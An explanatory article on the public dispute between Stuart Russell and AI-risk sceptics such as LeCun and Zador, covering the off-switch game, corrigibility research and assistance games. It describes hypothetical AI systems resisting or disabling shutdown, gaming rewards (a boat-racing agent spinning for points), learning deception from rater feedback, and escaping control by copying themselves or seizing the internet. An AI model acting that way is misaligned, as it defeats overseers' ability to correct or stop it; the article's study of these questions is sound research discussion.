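# The public dispute between Stuart Russell and the AI researchers who dismissed catastrophic risk, 2015 to 2019

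## Who argued with whom, and over what

Between 2015 and 2019, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and several other well-known researchers disagreed in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Russell held that it could. He thought a very capable machine with a fixed objective can do great harm because the objective leaves out something people care about, and he wanted his field to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the alarm was misplaced, though not all for the same reason. The dispute took place in magazine interviews, on conference stages, in an opinion essay and in a long Facebook comment thread, with very little of it in journals.

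### The people

Russell came to the dispute as an insider. He and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and it taught the method he criticised. He pointed this out in 2019, telling his opponents to "check the textbook" if they doubted that AI researchers assume a fixed and known objective.

LeCun led Facebook's AI laboratory and by 2019 was the company's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. Ng was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had earlier taught machine learning at Stanford, co-founded the online teaching company Coursera and helped create the Google Brain project (Harris, 2015, *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*). LeCun and Ng had both helped make deep learning the dominant method in AI, as had Yoshua Bengio of the Université de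 Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

Two of the sceptics, Etzioni and Zador, were not leaders of deep learning. Etzioni, a former computer science professor at the University of Washington, ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. He joined the dispute in 2019, when he and LeCun wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American, and he argued mostly from biology.

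Some participants used credentials as evidence. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, Etzioni told the audience that the people on Elon Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" (Metz 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, *New York Times*). Russell was an obvious exception, and Metz also quotes another, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Etzioni may have been right about most AI scientists in 2018, but that would not settle whether the minority's argument is sound.

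Bengio agreed in part with both sides. In 2019 he agreed with LeCun that the danger had little to do with the Terminator films, and that machines that powerful were not coming soon. He also said he liked Russell's approach to the problem, and thought it "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

### The vocabulary

An objective, also called the objective function or the reward, is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise. Metz describes a system that OpenAI, a research laboratory, trained to maximise points in a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to race well, but points were a slightly different objective, and the system collected them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

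Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to learn from examples. The program consists of many layers of simple calculating units, and training gradually adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the answers improve. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto trained such a network on a million images, and it beat systems that experts had refined for decades, according to *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, a blog post by NVIDIA, which made his processors. Engineers choose the objective and the examples, but they don't program in a description of features such as a cat's ear. The training process finds a way of scoring well, which the engineers may not have foreseen.

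An instrumental goal is something worth pursuing only because it helps achieve something else. Suppose a machine's sole task is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so acquiring them becomes an instrumental goal. The example comes from a 2014 reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in California focused on the dangers of advanced AI.

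Value alignment means making a system's objective or behaviour agree with what people want. A social network that ranks posts by clicks will tend to promote clickbait, though few of its users would ask for it. The mismatch between the network's objective and its users' wishes may be small, and the company can correct it if someone notices in time.

Superintelligence is a machine intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not qualify because it could only play Go. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected that the idea is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions and minds cannot be ranked along a single line. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He agreed that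 nothing can be learned from comparing AlphaGo with a search engine, but argued that a machine could still surpass people in every dimension that matters.

### From Bostrom's book to the Facebook thread

The public argument started with *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what would happen once machines surpassed people in general intelligence. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 2 August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking was voicing similar fears.

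The first organised reply came on Edge.org, a website where scientists comment on one another's essays. On 14 November 2014 it published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and its editor, John Brockman, invited responses of up to 500 words. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion that distracted engineers from real harms, such as the unpaid use of human translators' work to train translation software. He imagined cheap, home-printed drones that kill people, and said it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system send them out, because the danger lies in the drone. The example is persuasive for a weapon that anyone can use, but weaker for tasks that need long planning, where the competence of whoever is in charge matters a great deal.

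Some of the invited comments closely resembled arguments made in the later dispute. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who feared AI were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that being clever is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. Kelly doubted that an AI system would gain anything by making itself unalterable. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI offered only an extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips.

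Luke Muehlhauser, who directed MIRI, answered Smolin, Pinker and Kelly in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. He replied to Smolin that the case did not rest on Moore's law. He agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and said the danger came from this separation. More resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, he argued, so a machine could threaten people without any wish to rule them. He replied to Kelly that a system has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if nobody changes it. Russell then added a comment to the Edge page along similar lines. Nearly five years later, LeCun and Zador made an argument very like Pinker's, and Russell gave them much the same answer.

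On 19 November 2014, five days after Lanier's talk appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives also came. They tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk said, according to LeCun, who was there. A few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers for Tesla's self-driving project. By July 2017 Zuckerberg and Musk were arguing in public. Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The dinner itself became public only in 2018, when Metz reported it.

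On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, released an open letter. More than 70 researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the number later passed 8,000. The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts Russell first and includes Bengio, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking. It also includes LeCun and Etzioni but not Ng or Zador, though it covers only a small part of those who signed.

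The two sceptics' signatures show little about their views on catastrophic risk. The letter contains no forecast, no mention of extinction and no claim that machines might escape control. Someone who thought Musk quite wrong could still sign its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". But in the last paragraph the signatories call research on robust and beneficial AI "both important and timely" and refer to work that researchers can take up today. LeCun and Etzioni therefore accepted in January 2015 that some work of this kind should begin.

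Later that year Ng made the best-known remark of the dispute, comparing fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when they expected superintelligence, and presented their answers as evidence against Bostrom. The two sides were still meeting in person in January 2017, when LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom and Musk attended a private Future of Life Institute gathering at Asilomar, California.

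The quarrel between Russell and LeCun became personal in spring 2017. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would have no drive to preserve themselves, because nobody would build one in. In a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, which had appeared by 27 March (Fortune, 2017), Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay in working order whatever its designers build in. Two years later, LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid. The passage LeCun quoted does not contain the word, but it ends with Russell saying that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms".

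The dispute peaked in the autumn of 2019. Zador and LeCun's essay appeared on 26 September, and LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook. In the thread that followed, a reader raised instrumental goals, Russell joined in, and Bengio asked LeCun for his response. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* dates the thread to the end of September. The exchange survives because a reader copied it to a forum under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which sets out his alternative at length, was published in October.

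### Three questions under one headline

The participants were answering three separate questions, and a person can combine answers to them in several ways without contradiction. Newspapers tended to present this as a single dispute between experts who feared killer robots and experts who did not. They covered the 2015 letter this way within days. The headline matter of CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* included a phrase about AI "developing beyond human control", which has no equivalent in the letter.

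The first question was whether a catastrophe of this kind is possible at all, and fewer people denied it than the headlines implied. A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), preserves a fuller wording of Ng's remark about Mars, in which he conceded that "there could be a race of killer robots in the far future". At Asilomar a moderator asked nine panellists whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes, and Musk said no, which the audience took as a joke. LeCun came closest to a denial, but he disputed only that anyone would build a threat to humanity by accident, writing in 2019 that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". He did not dispute that machines could become far more capable than people.

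The two camps were closer than they sounded on how soon the danger might come. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did, and those scientists' median date for a 50% chance of it was 2050. Nobody's forecasts deserved much trust. Metz notes that LeCun thought a program of AlphaGo's strength unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced it in January 2016. But many others were surprised too, and playing Go at champion level is far from general intelligence.

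The sharpest disagreement was over whether to start work now. Ng did not work on the danger because he thought it was far off. Muehlhauser thought it was probably decades away but wanted work to begin at once, because he expected the problem to be very hard and to need decades of preparation. LeCun's position is less clear. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarised a talk in which LeCun said that people should discuss the issue but not yet act on it. If the summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the letter he signed.

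Russell told LeCun in the Facebook thread that a more capable machine with the wrong objective would be a problem, and that one need not know how the machine will achieve its objectives to see this. His own argument did not depend on when such a machine would be built.

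## Russell's case: a fixed objective is enough to cause harm

Russell set out his argument at length in *Human Compatible*, and more briefly in the October 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum that he based on one of its chapters. He was attacking what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In outline, the argument runs:

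1. A machine built on the standard model pursues the objective people give it, and nothing else.
2. People cannot write down an objective that covers everything they care about.
3. The more capable the machine, the more damage it can do to the things they left out.
4. A machine cannot achieve much once someone has switched it off, so almost any objective gives a capable machine a reason to prevent that.

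Therefore a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective could do catastrophic harm that nobody intended, and people might not be able to stop it.

Suppose a delivery system's score depends only on how many parcels it delivers. If driving faster past a school gains even one extra parcel, the highest-scoring plan includes driving faster, because the score gives no weight to the danger to children. A weak system may never find that plan, but a stronger one will find more plans like it and carry them out on a larger scale. Russell writes in the book that the standard model "worked well when the machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action", a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his 2020 review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell's main example from existing technology is social-media software that maximises clicks.

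The argument also requires that machines far more capable than people are possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from the AI100 study, had claimed that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell replied that the report offered no evidence for this, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. His reply is fair on whether such machines are possible, but the argument gives no probability for the catastrophe. It also does not show that engineers would fail to notice a bad objective while the machine was still weak enough to correct.

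### "We can always just switch it off"

Russell thought that perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers was that people could simply switch the machine off. He answered that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it, for the same reason that his coffee-fetching robot would stay in working order. Trying to switch off such a machine, he wrote, would be like trying to beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". Doing so would win the game, but AlphaGo is better than its opponent at finding the right squares.

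The comparison with AlphaGo is limited. By 2019 nobody could beat AlphaGo at Go, but anyone in the server room could have turned it off, because the program dealt only with Go positions. Russell's answer applies to a machine that knows it has an off switch, can interfere with it, and plans far enough ahead for the switch to matter. He assumes all of this when he calls the machine superintelligent. An off switch remains a sensible precaution for weaker systems.

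The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more practical difficulty in *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, when he discussed the similar idea of sealing AI systems off from the world. Russell imagines thousands of systems doing everything from driving cars to choosing what people read, and Alexander thought sealing them all off would be no more realistic than sealing off electricity. The same problem arises with switching them off, even if none of them resists.

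### Would a clever machine have better goals?

Russell argued that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. He traces this idea to the philosopher David Hume, and Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis. Russell used it to answer people who expect a very intelligent machine to work out for itself what it ought to do. For example, a self-driving car will go to whatever address its passenger enters, and making it a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

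The roboticist Rodney Brooks made what Russell considered the most explicit objection. Brooks did not believe that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had set it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans". Russell agreed that the machine might understand the problems perfectly well, but if they concern something its objective omits, understanding them gives it no reason to stop. He added that the harm was inevitable in the case Brooks described, because Brooks had supposed that the best plan for reaching the goal harmed people.

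Russell's argument is more convincing than Brooks's when the objective is a number, such as points in a game. Brooks's objection is stronger against a machine that takes instructions in ordinary language, because that machine has to use its knowledge of people to work out what an instruction means. A program able to outwit a whole society would probably not misread a request for paper clips. But a machine can know what someone meant without having it as an objective, so Brooks gives a reason to think the disaster is less likely but doesn't show that it is impossible. The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

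### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy, the beneficial-machines program, is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The machines' ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, a principle that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates.

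Alexander illustrates the difference with a machine that earns reward whenever its owner says "thank you". An ordinary reward-maximising machine, if powerful enough, might threaten the owner into repeating the words. Under Russell's proposal, the machine treats the words only as evidence that the owner is satisfied, so thanks given under threat would not count.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on a small mathematical model. Russell was one of its four authors, and the paper was partly a contribution to the public dispute. It cites a 2015 Tech Insider interview in which LeCun expressed much the same view that he gave the BBC.

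In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much it is worth to a particular person. The robot can act at once, before the person can intervene; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the person.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Suppose also that the person knows which value is correct and never makes a mistake.

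| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone even without a rule requiring it.

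People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. That beats acting only while *e* is below one third. At *e* = ½, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields 2. The robot has a reason to wait only if the person's decision carries information about the value of the action.

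The limit is much stricter for a confident robot. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting for a person who never errs, and loses by waiting for anyone else.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting as

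Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs, E[π′] measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, provided the person's decisions are better than random.

*The Off-Switch Game* argues that a robot should not always give way. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. The paper also argues against making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

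### Where the guarantee fails

The robot's calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are accurate. If the same action has a real 20% chance of harm and the person errs 10% of the time, waiting would yield 6.8 on average and acting only 4. But if the robot's model leaves out whatever causes the harm, and so puts the chance at 1%, the robot will calculate 8.9 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, and will therefore act.

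In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem with simulated robots. A person gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers her preferences from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. If its model of her preferences is correct, the robot serves her better than one that always obeys, and it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If the model lacks some of the features she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model does much less harm, because the robot obeys more and still learns what she wants.

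Milli and colleagues, again including Russell, also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks how many it would have followed if each order had been its only evidence. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model is probably wrong and it keeps obeying. This helped in the simulations. They recommend that, for the time being, designers "err on the side of obedience".

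Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined the effect of a simple programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework from which the off-switch game comes. In his example, an action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot counts the −50 as +54. That robot expects the action to do good whatever the person prefers, so it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which makes an average loss of 2.5, more than the gains in the other cases can offset.

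Carey then supposed that engineers force the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now achieve an average of 0.9 by first ordering the safe alternative and then shutting down any robot that disobeys. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the point at which the person could press the button. Carey chose these numbers to illustrate his point, and they don't measure how common such errors are. His example does show that the theorem gives no protection against a robot with a wrong model of human values, and such protection is a large part of a switch's purpose. He concluded that the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

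The guarantee can fail in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and others have since shown that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. Uncertainty is therefore not enough, but it is still needed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without it will disable the switch if the person is imperfectly rational.

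A more basic objection is that the game leaves out the hardest part, which is building a robot that wants what is best for the person. The robot in the game already wants this and only has to find out what is best. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection, calling the construction of such a robot "a difficult open problem", and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also aims to guarantee that a machine accepts shutdown, using a small set of specially designed reward functions.

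The objection is right about what the theorem proves, but that is not a fair reason to dismiss the result. LeCun and others had claimed that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off, and the game identifies conditions under which it would and would not. However, the result is about incentives, and it does not show how to give a real machine the incentives it describes.

The robot also needs a starting set of possibilities about what people want. Alexander takes an example from the book in which a robot learns that someone values paper clips at 80 cents, when she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the starting set leaves out that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it, but if the set includes every possibility, the robot learns only what she wanted at one minute in one room. Russell admitted that there was "no working example"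 of a system that solves this kind of problem, though he thought the general idea fitted within current machine learning.

A philosophical objection goes further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person acts at least roughly as if she had a utility function, a single scale on which she could rank every outcome. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values cannot be measured against each other, there is no such scale to discover. Being unsure which utility function a person has does not account for the possibility that she has none.

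### How readers received the book

Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* enthusiastically. He thought Russell had made the risk sound ordinary, and called it "a bizarrely normal, respectable book". It mattered to him that Russell, unlike Bostrom, was a leading AI scientist. He also enjoyed Russell's harshness towards colleagues. One section of the book, "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", collects arguments that Russell found too weak to deserve a full answer, such as the claim that superhuman AI must be harmless because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

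Hanson was much less convinced. He noted that Russell approvingly quotes Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both seem to want a couple of bright people to start on the problem without anyone panicking. But Hanson objected that Russell was actually proposing that the whole field give up simple fixed objectives and build machines that infer the preferences of all humans from everything humans have ever done. He did not think Russell had come close to justifying "such a huge ask".

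Hanson also thought it was too early. Russell estimated in the book that superintelligence was about eighty years away, and Hanson compared his warning to one made about nuclear weapons in 1500. Engineers usually wait for a fairly concrete design before working out how it might fail, and Hanson saw no reason to treat AI differently. Future AI might also consist of many small services, as the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested, none with much influence over the world. A bad objective in one of them would then do limited damage, and Russell's argument would be much weaker.

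Russell and Hanson also disagreed about whom a machine should serve. Russell feared that a robot loyal only to its owner would steal from other people's bank accounts or exploit every legal loophole on the owner's behalf, so he wanted it to take everyone's preferences into account. He admitted that nobody would buy a completely impartial robot and that it might need some extra loyalty to its owner. Hanson pointed out that any extra loyalty could lead the robot to steal again. He thought other owners' robots would watch for cheating and discourage it, much as people do now. That would work only while the robots were roughly equal in ability and their owners wanted the rules enforced.

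Russell had more success with the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose 2020 edition criticises the standard model in its opening chapter and includes a version of the off-switch game.

### From the game to working assistants

Such models belong to a wider family called assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see. For years researchers solved only tiny ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, gives two reasons. Making good decisions while tracking many possible goals takes an enormous amount of computation, and the machine needs a realistic model of how people behave.

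Their own game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from one of more than 10^400 possible blueprints, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint, by working out the plan. Assistants trained with a standard method learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do, and plans ahead with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. Working with a simulated person, it placed about 26% of the house and saved the person around 65 actions. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper placed about 3%.

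Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people, who rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. The participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one wrongly placed block, the assistant would often remove the others like it.

This is good evidence that an assistant can usefully maintain uncertainty over a vast number of goals. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the experiment had no off switch and the goal was a blueprint that a computer can check block by block, which is not true of human preferences in general. The paper also mentions a variant that rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warns that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. Russell had been warning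 about this kind of mistake, which here took only a small change to the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will one day replace the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce ones that get high ratings. This method can reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and it discourages the system from asking questions. In the replacement they sketch, which they had not built, one language model would play the user and another would judge whether the task was done. The judge would become part of the objective, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes.

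*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies some of the same reasoning to existing language models. It describes REVOIR, a program that decides whether an assistant should ask a question or proceed with the task. REVOIR lists several guesses about what the user wants, estimates how much better the assistant could do once it had an answer, and subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user. In the worked example above, a faultless answer is worth 4 to the robot that is 80% sure and only 0.2 to the robot that is 99% sure, so a small penalty would stop the second robot from asking.

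On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Another language model simulated the users. REVOIR looks ahead only a limited amount because an exact solution would take too much computation. It also doesn't change the underlying language model, which keeps whatever it learned in training.

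The theory has also advanced. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods, with guarantees, for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated rounds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can learn about a person's goal by watching her. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, seeing her take such an action cannot make the machine certain which goal she has, however rational she is.

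### What Russell says now

Large language models make the first step of Russell's 2019 argument less secure, because it assumed that people choose the machine's objective. Engineers choose how to train a language model, but the training may give it goals that they neither chose nor know about. Russell said in CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023) that nobody knew whether these systems had learned internal goals, or what those goals might be. This offers little comfort, since making a machine uncertain about human preferences doesn't help if it has some other goal altogether.

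In February 2026, Russell said in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe" and that companies could not fix it by adding safety measures afterwards, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He also compared the industry with European nuclear plants, which must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some engineers at AI companies had told him they put the risk of human extinction at 60 or 70%, and he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures he gave imply a factor of 6 or 7 million. He was also comparing a yearly limit with a total risk, and the engineers' numbers are private guesses.

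Much of what Russell now says is about governments. In Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026) he accused them of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every person on Earth. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Nils Gilman recounts Russell telling him that one company head did not expect governments to step in before a Chernobyl-scale disaster. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced systems, Russell replied that slowing down was the wrong way to think about it, comparing it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he wanted "a barrier across the track", which a company could pass only by showing that its system was safe, as aircraft makers already have to do.

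Russell plainly expects advanced AI much sooner than he once did. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, one to four years away. The eighty years in his book referred to superintelligence, so the two estimates are for slightly different things. He also raised a new objection to the idea of switching machines off. He suggested that they might take control of the internet, so that people could stop them only by shutting it down, which would cause enormous economic damage and perhaps millions of deaths.

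His account of self-preservation has shifted too. In 2019 he insisted that a machine would avoid being switched off only because it could not achieve its objective if it were off. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he said that today's systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", and that people know this from observation and to some extent from measurement, but he named no experiment. Even if he is right about the behaviour, a language model might have learned it from human writing, which would be a different explanation from the one he gave in 2019.

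Russell still supports the beneficial-machines program. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he recommends machines that are never completely certain of their goal and that serve all of humanity, unlike today's chatbots, which flatter a single user. He also calls for a universal off switch based on cryptography, which a dangerous model could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. In the 2016 game, the robot left its switch alone because it had a reason to. The switch he now describes would have to work on a machine without such a reason, which is what Carey asked for in 2017.

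## LeCun and Zador's case: intelligence brings no drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay for Scientific American, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. People make this mistake, they argued, because the two went together in human evolution, but a machine could be very intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. Russell agreed with that, so the point does not refute his argument.

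### Where instincts come from

LeCun and Zador defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, and in animals it came from natural selection. Creatures that tried to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so those drives are now wired into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, as horns and claws did. LeCun and Zador saw no reason why intelligence would make an animal want to dominate others, any more than horns do.

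LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They concluded that in machines intelligence and survival are "decoupled", and that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They found it understandable that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom cleverness helped an individual gain rank and have offspring. Science fiction had since turned the link into something like a law of nature, with HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator* both attacking people to survive.

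LeCun and Zador's argument is a good one against the view that intelligence alone produces ambition. It explains why animals have survival instincts, and it fits how existing machines behave. A chess program can beat every human player without showing any reluctance to be closed. Anyone who expects a machine to want power therefore has to explain what would make it do so.

But the argument fails if self-protective behaviour can come from anything other than natural selection, and there are at least two other possible sources. One is Russell's, that staying in working order helps with almost any task. The other is imitation, because language models learn from human writing. LeCun (2024) himself, in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, listed among the faults of these models that they "mimic behaviors from the training set". A model could pick up something resembling a human drive this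 way, without having evolved and without anyone deciding to build it in.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

To question the link between intelligence and dominance, LeCun and Zador asked readers to imagine that humans had evolved from another intelligent animal. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy and no ruling matriarch. Males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador thought these and other observations suggested that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

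The comparison between the sexes is the best part of the argument. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why the males fight more. But the choice of species helps the argument. Female African savanna elephants live in families led by an old matriarch, and they are not obviously less intelligent than Asian elephants. Testosterone doesn't reliably predict dominance either, since females usually outrank males among bonobos and spotted hyenas. Male chimpanzees often rise in rank by forming alliances, which takes some intelligence, so intelligence can at least help an animal that already wants to dominate.

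These complications don't damage the main claim. To show that a creature can be clever without craving rank, one example is enough.

But elephants also illustrate the danger Russell had in mind. Asian elephants have lost most of their former range to farms, roads and towns. The people who cleared the forests wanted the land and were much better than elephants at getting it, though most had no wish to dominate elephants.

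### The risks they accepted

LeCun and Zador worried more about other risks from AI than about an accidental takeover. They thought armies would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, which might lead to new kinds of warfare. They mentioned an estimate that AI could displace 47% of American jobs in the long run, and warned that some workers would be left behind and that inequality might grow unless governments changed their fiscal policies. They also listed failures in systems on which lives depend, misuse by "bad actors", and dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

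LeCun and Zador's worst case was a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots. They wrote that even then the robots would "remain under our command, and we will have only ourselves to blame".

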